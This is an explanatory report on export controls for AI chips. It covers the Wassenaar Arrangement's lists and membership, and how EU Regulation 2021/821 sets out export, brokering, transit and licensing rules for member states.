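# The Wassenaar Arrangement and EU Regulation 2021/821 as Export Controls on AI Chips, and Their Limits

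## Export controls and the AI chip supply chain

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to civilian products that an army could also use, known as dual-use goods, and have recently extended the controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. European states take most of their common rules from two instruments. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states, which write shared lists of arms and dual-use goods and control the listed items under their own laws. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 gives the Wassenaar dual-use list, together with lists from other international bodies, direct legal force in the European Union.

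The EU's control list, Annex I, had no entry for AI chips until the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect on 15 November 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* includes advanced computing integrated circuits, as such chips are formally called, among the items the update covers. The EU usually updates the list once a year and can add items or change the thresholds of existing entries, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the software vendor AEB. The reach of the two instruments also matters outside Europe, because the United States, whose firms design most AI chips, has treated some friendly states that apply only these general rules as less than full allies.

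### Licences, lists and checks

An export licence, which EU law calls an "authorisation", is a government's permission to make an export. The exporter applies before shipping, and officials weigh the application. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat, they usually consider the destination country, the security situation around it, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end-user (whoever finally holds the item) and the buyer's declared end-use. In the EU, applicants must give complete information on the end-user, the destination and the end-use, and exporters must keep detailed records for five years, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*.

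A licence requirement can restrict exports lightly or almost completely, depending on the licensing policy. An EU general authorisation lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship to friendly destinations such as Japan or the United States. By contrast, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that US officials at the time reviewed applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement worked as a ban in practice.

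The goods in question are mostly dual-use items, which *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The definition includes anything that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Technology" here means know-how, such as a blueprint or a production recipe. Read literally, the definition covers ordinary trucks and laptops. Governments do not want to license every laptop, so they need a narrower test for which exports require permission.

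Export controls usually rely on a control list, which describes items by measurable properties. Wassenaar's dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, including electronics and computers. An exporter compares the product's data sheet with the thresholds in the relevant entry, and a product that meets them needs a licence whoever the buyer is. Companies like this because they can work out for themselves whether a product is controlled, but they can also design products to fall below the thresholds. After the United States set its first thresholds for AI chips in 2022, as Allen and Goldston recount, American designers such as Nvidia continued to sell China slightly slower chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it revised the rules a year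 later.

A catch-all control works from the purpose of the export instead of the properties of the product. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an unlisted dual-use item needs authorisation if the authorities have told the exporter that it is or may be intended for one of these ends:

- weapons of mass destruction, or missiles able to deliver them;
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo;
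- use as a part in military goods that left a member state without proper authorisation.

An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it to the authority, which then decides whether the export needs authorisation. The control therefore depends on someone knowing the intended use. Article 4 can cover a modest chip bound for a missile laboratory, but a very powerful chip that will train a private company's chatbot is controlled only if it is on the list.

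US law also restricts exports to listed people and firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes the best known list, the Entity List, which names parties that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A sale to a listed party can require a licence even where the product and the destination would not. Allen and Goldston found no equivalent in the EU, whose members must use sanctions to block a particular company.

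All of these rules depend on what the exporter and the buyer declare, and end-user checks (US officials call them end-use checks) test whether those declarations are true. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. BIS may check a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods have arrived. An official gathers information on the transaction, visits the buyer and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying with the rules, and "unfavorable" means that there are signs of diversion or other misuse. "Unverified" means that the official could not complete the check, for example, because the company refused access or could not be found.

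According to the same audit, US officers carried out 676 such checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 favorable and 38 unfavorable, and the other 94, about one in seven, were inconclusive. The choice of targets was weaker still. Staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand; one specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and most of the staff interviewed did not know or did not use the agency's own criteria for high-risk shipments. These figures concern the evasion of sanctions on Russia, and results for AI chips could be better or worse. But BIS uses the same kind of check for its other controlled exports, and even a favorable rating only describes what an officer found on the day of the visit.

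### What AI compute consists of

AI compute means the chips, servers and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, together with access to them. The basic unit is the AI chip, a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which Nvidia, a Californian company, first sold for video games. Manufacturers mount several chips, commonly eight, in a server, a rack-mounted computer with its own memory, power supply and network connections. Data centre operators link hundreds or thousands of servers so that they can work on one model together. Training a leading model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

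Most people who use AI chips don't own them. They rent time on them from a cloud provider, sending programs and data and receiving results over the internet. A customer in Singapore may be using chips in Finland. Because no chip is exported, remote access fits awkwardly under rules developed around shipments of goods.

AI chips also differ from older supercomputer processors in the number formats they handle. A computer uses a fixed number of bits, or binary digits, to store each value. A 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit format keeps only about three, and an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values. Scientific simulations need the 64-bit format. A program that models the weather or a nuclear explosion computes the state of the system at one moment, uses the result to compute the next, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. Each step introduces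 small rounding errors that carry forward, and in a sensitive system they can grow until the answer is worthless.

An AI model tolerates far more rounding. It consists of billions of numbers called weights, and each output is the sum of many small contributions, so no single weight has to be exact and many of the errors cancel. Training also adjusts the weights repeatedly, which corrects some of the rounding error. Engineers use 32 bits for a few sensitive sums and 16 or 8 for most of the rest.

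Shorter numbers make calculation faster. The circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so a designer can fit many more short-number multipliers on the same silicon. A 16-bit number also takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit one, and a quarter of the time to move. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, at close to 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second but under 70 trillion 64-bit ones. A control list that counts only 64-bit arithmetic therefore greatly understates such a chip's usefulness for AI.

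### Who holds which step

No country makes an AI chip alone. Allen and Goldston cite an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before the finished product reaches its customer. But a few steps have only one or two suppliers in the world, and any government with jurisdiction over one of those suppliers has leverage over everyone else.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for leading chips, so they send their designs to Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines that use it. German firms supply ASML with mirrors and lasers. Japan provides other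 factory equipment and many of the purest chemicals, and South Korean firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. American companies also make essential factory equipment, which is part of the reason US law can apply to factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

Controls of this kind can fail. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for shipments of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan's rules did not apply outside Japan, but it defeated the purpose of the controls.

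European officials rarely decide on the first sale of an AI chip, because no European firm designs them on anything like Nvidia's scale, but they do decide on exports of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese ministers announced controls on this equipment in March 2023, but Japan began to enforce its rules only in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese buyers took advantage of the delay. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston report, China imported $5 billion worth of such equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that her rules were of little use unless "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

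Europe's other role is in re-export. European distributors, universities and cloud companies buy large numbers of American-designed chips, and any of them could resell them. The EU regulation treats the re-export of foreign goods as an export, and it lets national authorities stop listed goods in transit if they may be bound for weapons programmes or for military use under an embargo. US rules also apply to many American products when they move from one foreign country to another. A server with AI chips shipped from Rotterdam to a buyer outside the EU can therefore need permission from the US government and, since November 2025, from the Dutch government.

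### From CoCom to October 2022

The present system descends from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which worked from 1950 to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. It grew to 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, but had neither a treaty nor a charter, as *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-proliferation organisation NTI, notes. After the Cold War, its members saw little sense in an East–West embargo. They agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. The Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where negotiators agreed on it in December 1995, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, once the core of the bloc CoCom had targeted. Unlike CoCom, it singles out no country, as the Center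 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) notes, and each participating state makes its own licensing decisions. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 replaced the previous dual-use regulation, from 2009, on 9 September 2021 (European Sources Online) and kept the international control lists as its foundation.

On 7 October 2022 the United States acted outside this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, on the US control list. It also required licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers or advanced Chinese chip factories, extended its jurisdiction over some foreign-made products, and restricted the help that Americans could give to those factories. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified this by China's use of such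 chips in advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The legal text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), appeared in the Federal Register six days later. The new rules applied to China as a whole because Washington had for years blocked chip sales to the Chinese military but allowed them to Chinese companies, some of which were shells that passed the goods on. To put pressure on governments that obstruct end-user checks, BIS also announced that it would add a company to a public list of unverified parties if a check could not go ahead within 60 days, and that it could move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Washington had briefed its allies but had not waited for them, and one US official conceded to Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

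## What participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement commits a state to

States participating in the Wassenaar Arrangement promise to control the items on its common lists. Any of them may control more, so the United States broke no Wassenaar commitment when it put AI chips on its own control list in October 2022. The promise is political, and no court can enforce it. The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat calls the group's decisions "politically binding", and NTI points out that the Arrangement has no formal means of enforcing them. The founding text, the Initial Elements of July 1996, fills only five pages before its appendices in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015).

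### The duty to control

Under the Initial Elements, a participating state must control every item on two lists, one of arms and one of dual-use items, to prevent unauthorised transfers and re-transfers. A state can still approve any export on its own, because the Arrangement has no common licensing office and no state can veto a sale that another has approved. CoCom was stricter, since its members needed one another's consent to sell the most sensitive listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

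Participation also doesn't entitle a state to buy controlled goods from other participating states. Dutch officials can refuse a shipment to Mexico, which participates, as freely as one to Brazil, which does not.

Some governments have qualified even the basic duty. In a footnote to the Initial Elements, Russia and Ukraine describe the dual-use list as a "reference list" that helps a state select goods. On that reading, a government could leave an item off its national list without breaking its commitment. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked to be removed.

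The commitment extends slightly beyond the lists. In 2003 the participating states agreed to require licences for unlisted dual-use items bound for military use in a country under an arms embargo, once the authorities have alerted the exporter. This is similar to the military part of the EU's catch-all control. The states have also adopted guidance, which governments use as they see fit, on matters such as re-exports, company compliance programmes and transfers of know-how by email or telephone. There are now 25 guidance documents, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of the Secretariat to a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty.

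### The two lists

The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition, together with the related production equipment, software and technology. The dual-use list has nine numbered categories, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) presents in this order:

1. special materials and related equipment
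2. materials processing
3. electronics
4. computers
5. telecommunications (part 1) and information security (part 2)
6. sensors and lasers
7. navigation and avionics
8. marine
9. aerospace and propulsion

Every category has the same five parts, lettered A to E. Part A covers systems, equipment and components, part B the equipment for testing, inspecting and producing them, part C materials, part D software and part E technology. In Category 3, for example, chips fall under part A, the machines that make them under part B, the light-sensitive coatings those machines need under part C, the software for a controlled item under part D and the production recipe under part E. A company that needs a licence to export a chip will therefore usually need one to send the chip's design files as well.

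General notes at the front of the list set how far the controls on software and technology reach. Know-how required to develop or produce a listed item stays controlled even if a firm applies it to an unlisted product. But the controls don't apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research, and they generally exempt software that anyone can buy over the counter or obtain freely.

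Two annexes, the Sensitive List and its subset, the Very Sensitive List, cover the items that worry governments most. States have promised "extreme vigilance" over exports of very sensitive items, though each applies its own conditions. National law also refers to the annexes. For example, the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks items from them with the letters WS and WVS.

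The dual-use items that participating states choose to control should be major or key elements in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The states also consider whether buyers can get an item elsewhere, whether export controls on it would work, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. These criteria fit a radar component better than an AI chip, whose military value depends mostly on what its owner runs on it. A chip can still qualify, but the case for it has to rest on military capability, so a government that only wants to keep its own AI companies ahead would need another basis for controls.

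### Reports to the other participants

The states report to one another on their exports and refusals. How much they report depends on the item.

| Items | Refused licences | Approved licences or deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use items outside the two annexes | Totals, twice a year | No report required |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 | Totals, twice a year |
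| Arms in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms | None specified | Deliveries, every six months |

The reports on refusals of sensitive items are the most useful because they are meant to include the names of the buyer and any middlemen, the stated end-use and the reason for the refusal. A licensing officer in South Korea can learn that Germany refused to allow a sale to a particular trading company, and why. Reports on approvals of the same items give only the item number, the quantity and the destination country.

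One state's refusal to license an export does not bind the others. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a Sensitive List item to a buyer in Malaysia, and South Korea approves an essentially identical sale two years later, South Korea must notify all the other participating states, preferably within 30 days of the approval and at most within 60. It need not consult Germany first, and the goods may arrive before the notice is sent. The rule applies for three years after a refusal and only to items in the two annexes. It may still discourage a government from undercutting its partners, because the partners will find out.

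All these reports cover only exports to non-participating states, so sales between participating states, including Russia, fall outside the reporting rules. The states also keep what they exchange confidential, so an outsider cannot check whether a given government files its reports on time or at all.

### Consensus

The Plenary, a yearly meeting of all participating states in Vienna, makes all decisions by consensus. Any one state can therefore block an addition to the lists, a removal from them or the admission of a new participant, but it has no say over another state's licences.

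An Experts Group of technical specialists, which the Netherlands chaired in 2026, prepares changes to the lists. Governments submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Plenary then agreed on changes to entries for high-performance computers and lasers, among others, and added controls on supersonic flight technology.

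The most recent Plenary with a published outcome met on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The states also dropped controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair mentioned no change to the entries for chips or computers. The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but no outcome had appeared by 4 December.

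A change agreed in Vienna has no effect on exporters until governments write it into national law, which they do at different speeds and in different ways. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, based its 2024 guide to controlled exports on the Wassenaar list of December 2023. Norway, which is outside the EU, copies the EU's list into its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. Two participating states can therefore apply different editions of the same list for months, so an exporter has to check the national version.

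### Who gets in

The Initial Elements set out what the existing participants should consider when a state applies to join:

- whether it produces or exports arms or industrial equipment;
- whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference in its national controls, a point the states added in 2003;
- whether it follows the rules of the other export control groups and adheres to the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
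- whether it has "fully effective" export controls.

The participating states weigh these criteria, and an applicant can fall short on one and still be admitted. They admitted India in December 2017, although it has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was still lobbying in 2023 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the corresponding body for nuclear exports. Because admission needs consensus, a single opponent can also delay a state that meets every criterion. No state has joined since India, and the 2025 Plenary reviewed pending applications but announced no admissions.

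The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 participating states. They include 26 of the 27 EU members and six other states wholly or partly in Europe: Norway, Russia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The rest are Argentina, Canada, Mexico and the United States in the Americas; Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific; and South Africa, the only African participant.

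The participating states include the United States, home of Nvidia, the Netherlands, home of ASML, and South Korea, home of several memory makers. They do not include Taiwan, home of TSMC, which leaves a major gap in coverage of the AI chip supply chain. Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China are also missing, as is Cyprus, the only EU member outside the Arrangement.

### Membership as a sign of reliability

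Membership does not reliably identify states with dependable export controls. Russia remains a participant, although it has invaded Ukraine, another participating state, and is under an EU arms embargo. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a participant. Russia still sits in the Plenary, while most of the other participants now devote much of their enforcement effort to keeping listed goods away from it.

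Russia's membership also affects the other members. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a SIPRI study of events in 2023 by Brockmann and Héau, found that Russia had prevented consensus on key decisions, including the choice of chairs, in the three export control groups to which it belongs. Russia also reportedly blocked new Wassenaar entries. Wassenaar has coped better than the other two groups. Its annual statement comes from the chair and needs no consensus, and Italy, Japan and South Korea have since held the chair in turn. SIPRI reported that the groups still made incremental updates to their lists in 2025 despite the war. The Arrangement still functions, but Russia's agreement to its lists gives other members little reason to export sensitive equipment to Russia.

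Cyprus is the opposite case, a state bound by EU law to apply Wassenaar's controls without being a participant. It was still outside in October 2026 because Türkiye, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, has long blocked its entry, and the quality of its controls has little to do with its absence. Under Regulation 2021/821, Cyprus must license exports of everything on the EU's list, including the items that come from Wassenaar. Its legal duty is firmer than that of any participating state outside the EU, since EU courts can enforce it. But Cyprus does not take part in the Wassenaar negotiations where most of those entries are written, and it does not receive the refusal notices as a participant. In 2023 it formally declared that it would follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile technology. Wassenaar offers no such status and has no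 observers.

Taiwan's absence also has a diplomatic explanation, since no participating state has formal diplomatic relations with it and admission needs the agreement of all 42. Taiwan nevertheless licenses exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, using lists modelled on the EU's. Israel and Singapore also draw on the international lists in their national controls. A government that looked only at the membership list would badly underestimate the export controls in force in these three.

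Countries outside the Arrangement can easily copy its list, and the Arrangement encourages them to. Molnár described the lists as "a public good" open to every interested country, and his Secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the group. The United Arab Emirates' *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025), for example, refers to the Wassenaar list and those of the other export control groups, and adds a category for chemical weapons materials and another for nationally restricted goods. Exporters in the UAE therefore work with much the same kind of list as exporters in the EU.

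The text of a control list reveals little about how officials apply it, however. A state can adopt the list quickly, but it needs years to train licensing officers to recognise front companies and customs officers to identify controlled goods. The most practical difference between joining the Arrangement and copying its list is probably access to the confidential exchange of information. An official in Abu Dhabi reviewing a doubtful application would receive no Wassenaar notice that three other governments had already refused the same buyer, unless one of them chose to pass it on.

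China has its own export control law and dual-use regulations. On 24 July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce prohibited exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry also forbade organisations abroad to pass Chinese-made dual-use items to them. It was retaliating for EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, imposed in the EU's latest package against Russia. China's controls may be quite effective, but they serve different purposes from those of Brussels or Washington. At the United Nations, China has repeatedly criticised the export control groups for restricting peaceful trade.

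Membership is evidence that every existing participant once accepted the state's controls as good enough, that the state has agreed to work from the common lists, and that it can see which buyers others have refused. It is weak evidence of how strictly the state licenses exports or how well it checks end-users, and, as Russia shows, no evidence that the state still shares the others' aims. Anyone deciding whether to trust a country with sensitive goods has to look at its licensing record and enforcement, and Washington does not treat all participants alike.

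For AI chips, the membership list is an even poorer guide to which states control exports, because Wassenaar's common control list has no entry written for them. Argentina could keep every Wassenaar commitment and still allow AI chips to be exported without a licence, provided the chips stayed below the list's older thresholds. Cyprus has never been admitted to Wassenaar, but since November 2025 it has had to require a licence for the most powerful AI chips.

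## How Regulation 2021/821 turns the lists into law

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 turns the political promises of Wassenaar into legal duties for exporters. It applies in every member state without a national act to adopt it, so exporters across the EU follow the same articles and the same list of goods, Annex I, which the Commission amends under Article 17. Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces the articles in an unofficial online copy.

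Member states handle almost everything else. Their officials grant and refuse licences, inspect companies and punish offences. The regulation does not give the Commission a licensing office or the power to overrule a member state that approves an export.

### What counts as an export

Under Article 2, a company exports an item by sending it out of the EU's customs territory. This includes re-exporting goods and sending them abroad for processing, even if they will come back. A foreign shipment passing through the EU also becomes an export if its final destination changes on the way and the carrier has to file a new exit declaration.

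Sending software or technology out of the EU by email, fax, telephone or "any other electronic means" is an export, and so is making it available in electronic form to someone outside the EU. An engineer in Eindhoven who puts a controlled chip design in a shared folder that a colleague in Penang can open has, on a plain reading, exported the design before the colleague downloads anything. Describing the technology over the telephone also counts. Hardware is exported only when it physically leaves the EU, so giving a customer abroad cloud access to a server in the EU does not export the server.

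The exporter is normally the party that holds the contract with the foreign buyer and can decide whether the goods are sent. A haulier or freight forwarder usually doesn't count as the exporter. If a company outside the EU owns the goods under the contract, its contracting partner inside the EU counts as the exporter, so that the authorities have an exporter within their jurisdiction.

### Listed and unlisted items

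Under Article 3, anyone who exports an item listed in Annex I needs an authorisation, whatever the buyer wants it for and wherever the buyer is, including the United States. Annex I has more than 1,800 items in ten categories, according to the European Commission's latest annual report on dual-use exports, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Nine categories correspond to Wassenaar's, and the tenth, numbered zero, covers nuclear materials and equipment.

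The catch-all control in Article 4 covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, for military end-use under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in illegally exported arms. The wording of the military clause is narrower than its name suggests. "Military end-use" means one of the following:

- building the item into arms or other listed military goods;
- using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, make or maintain such goods;
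- using unfinished products in a plant that makes them.

An army that buys unlisted AI servers to sort satellite images or plan its supplies falls under none of these uses, at least on a literal reading. A design bureau that uses the same servers to develop a missile fits them better, if the authorities accept that a server is "analytical equipment". The clause on weapons of mass destruction is broader because it covers any use "in connection with" developing, making or handling them.

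Article 2 defines arms embargoes as those imposed by a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, or by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by European leaders. It is therefore debatable whether the military clause covers China, although China is the destination for AI chips that most worries the US government.

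The exporter's duty also depends on how much the exporter knows. Exporters must act if the authority warns them of an Article 4 purpose or if they know of one themselves, but if they only suspect one, Article 4(3) lets each member state decide whether to require a licence. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), fifteen states require a licence on grounds of suspicion, including Italy, Austria and Sweden. Eleven do not, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. In Belgium, the rule applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in Brussels.

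A separate catch-all in Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance equipment that a buyer may use for repression. It is unlikely to apply to ordinary AI servers because it is limited to items specially designed for covert surveillance.

### Brokers, technicians and goods in transit

The regulation also covers some transactions in which nothing leaves the EU, but far more lightly than exports.

A broker arranges a sale between two countries outside the EU, as when a dealer in Paris finds a Malaysian buyer for AI servers in Taiwan. Under Article 6, the dealer needs an authorisation only for listed items, and only if the authority has said that the items may be intended for an Article 4 purpose. A dealer who knows of such a purpose must report it. Otherwise the sale needs no licence under the regulation, though the dealer would need one to ship the same servers from Paris. Transport, finance, insurance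 and general advertising don't count as brokering.

Technical assistance means repairs, training, advice and other technical services for people outside the EU, or for non-EU residents visiting the EU. Article 8 applies the same test as Article 6, with several exemptions. For instance, a technician needs no authorisation to help a customer in Japan or Canada, or to do the minimum needed to install and maintain equipment that already has an export licence.

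Article 7 covers foreign goods that only pass through the EU, such as servers flown from Taiwan to a third country via Frankfurt. If listed goods may be intended for an Article 4 purpose, the authorities can stop them or first require a licence. If the owner is outside the EU, the authorities can require the carrier or whoever filed the customs declaration to get the licence. Each member state on the route can stop the goods on its own territory.

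Member states may extend these three controls to unlisted items. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, 15 have extended the brokering rules, 16 the transit rules and six the technical assistance rules. Belgium has extended the transit and technical assistance rules in some of its regions. France has extended only the transit rules, and Germany has extended none of the three under the regulation.

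### National lists and how other states can use them

Under Article 9, a member state may also prohibit exports of items not listed in Annex I, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. Like Wassenaar's criteria, these grounds do not include commercial advantage. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states and give its precise reasons. The Commission then publishes the measure, along with a compilation of all national lists in force.

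Nineteen states have notified measures under Article 9, but fewer control anything extra, because several of the measures only give a minister the power to act. Others impose controls, such as the Dutch licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment and a German list that ranges from quantum computers to telephone interception centres.

A national list normally binds only exporters in the state that adopted it. That leaves an obvious way round it, since a buyer whom the Dutch authorities refuse can look for the same machine in Belgium, which has no Article 9 measures. Article 10 is meant to close this gap. Suppose that the Dutch list covers a type of etching machine that Annex I omits, and that a second-hand dealer in Antwerp wants to sell one to a buyer in Asia. Four things have to happen before the dealer needs a licence:

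1. The Netherlands puts the machine on its national list under Article 9.
2. The Commission publishes the Dutch measure.
3. The Belgian authority learns of the proposed sale and concludes that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.
4. The Belgian authority tells the dealer so.

If Belgium then refuses the licence, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. Belgium can do all this without writing a list of its own. But the Dutch list is not automatically binding in Belgium, and a sale can go ahead if no Belgian official notices it. Article 10 therefore works best between authorities that already talk to each other. The Commission has added functions to its secure network that let licensing officials report their use of Article 10 and, if they choose, exchange information on national lists. A 2025 Commission recommendation encourages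 this coordination but does not require it.

### Free movement inside the Union

Dual-use items can generally move freely between member states. Article 11 requires a licence only for items in Annex IV, a subset of Annex I for the most sensitive goods, such as nuclear plant and stealth materials. For other listed items, the seller has to state on the invoice or delivery note that they are subject to control if they leave the EU, and keep the records for at least three years.

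This freedom creates a risk that a company will move goods to the most lenient member state and export them from there. Article 11(2) lets a member state require a licence for moving goods to another member state if three conditions are all met. The seller or the authority must know that the goods will end up outside the EU. The export to that final destination must need a licence and not already be covered by a general or global one. The goods must also not be due for processing in the second member state. Thirteen states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, have adopted this rule, and Flanders can apply it but had not done so by May 2026. France, Italy, Spain and Poland have not adopted it.

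A second safeguard makes it harder for exporters to choose a lenient authority. An exporter applies for a licence in the state where it is based, even if the goods are elsewhere in the EU. To change authorities, a company would need a genuine exporter in another country, with its own contract with the buyer.

### Types of licence

Once a licence is necessary, the destination and the exporter's record largely determine which type applies. The types differ in how much an official sees before the goods leave. The European Commission gives these figures for 2024:

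| Licence | What it covers | Number in 2024 | Value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter and one end-user, usually for up to two years | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter and a type of item, for one or more end-users or countries, usually for up to two years | About 2,100 at most | €36.5 billion |
| National general | Any exporter in the issuing state that meets the conditions | 23,406 | About €1 billion |
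| EU general | Any exporter in the EU that meets the conditions | 89,388 | About €9 billion |

The number of global licences is the total of 133,470 minus the other three types. The amounts need some caution because global licences often carry estimated or open-ended values, member states report the use of general authorisations voluntarily, and a licensed export may never take place. A further type of licence covers large projects and can be valid for up to four years.

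An applicant for an individual licence normally has to supply an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what the goods are for. Article 15 requires officials to consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended end-use and the risk of diversion, but does not set how much weight each should have. For a global licence, the exporter normally needs an internal compliance programme, meaning its own procedures for checking buyers and uses, because it will do many of the checks that officials would otherwise do.

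Exporters can use a general authorisation without applying for it. The EU has eight, numbered EU001 to EU008, and EU001 accounts for almost all of their value, at €8.6 billion. It covers exports to ten countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and in Europe the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* explains the conditions. An exporter may ship any Annex I item except those listed in Section I of Annex II. It must cite EU001 on the customs declaration and notify its national authority within 30 days of first using the authorisation. It may not use EU001 if it knows, or the authority has told it, that the goods may be intended for an Article 4 purpose. A member state can also bar an exporter from using general authorisations if it has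 reason to doubt the exporter's ability to comply.

EU001 is in effect the EU's own list of friendly states. It includes only eight of the 16 Wassenaar participants outside the EU, leaving out Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. It also includes Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are not participants. South Korea's absence is the most striking, given its place in the chip supply chain. A separate authorisation, EU002, covers exports to South Korea, but only for a short list of entries, and the Irish summary lists none from the computer category. In 2024, member states approved individual licences worth €2.6 billion for South Korea, almost as much as for the United States.

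The Commission can add or remove destinations, and in May 2022 it removed Russia from the general authorisations that still included it. The Irish guidance still lists Russia under three of those authorisations, so an exporter should check the legal text before relying on a summary.

### Twenty-seven licensing systems

The regulation relies mainly on consultation to keep member states' licensing decisions consistent. An authority that refuses a licence must notify the others, and the refusal stays valid until the authority revokes it, with a review at least every three years. Before deciding on an application, an authority must check whether another state has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one with the same end-user and practically the same goods. If so, it must consult that state, which has ten working days to reply, or up to 30 if the case needs more information.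 The authority can still approve the export, but it must explain its decision to all the others. This is stricter than Wassenaar, under which a state can approve the sale first and report it later.

If a company applies in one member state for an individual licence to a destination outside the EU001 group while the goods are in another, the licensing authority must consult the second state, whose objection is binding. Customs officers in the port of departure can hold back a shipment, even one with a valid licence, if they suspect that the licensing authority lacked relevant information or that circumstances have changed. They must release the goods if the authority stands by its decision or does not answer in time.

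These rules do not produce identical decisions, because 27 governments apply the criteria through very different offices. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, licences come from the foreign ministry in Italy and Finland, a federal agency under the economics ministry in Germany, and the tax and customs authority in Portugal. Belgium has three licensing offices, one for each region. Because of the Brexit settlement, British officials also apply the regulation when they license exports from Northern Ireland to countries outside the EU.

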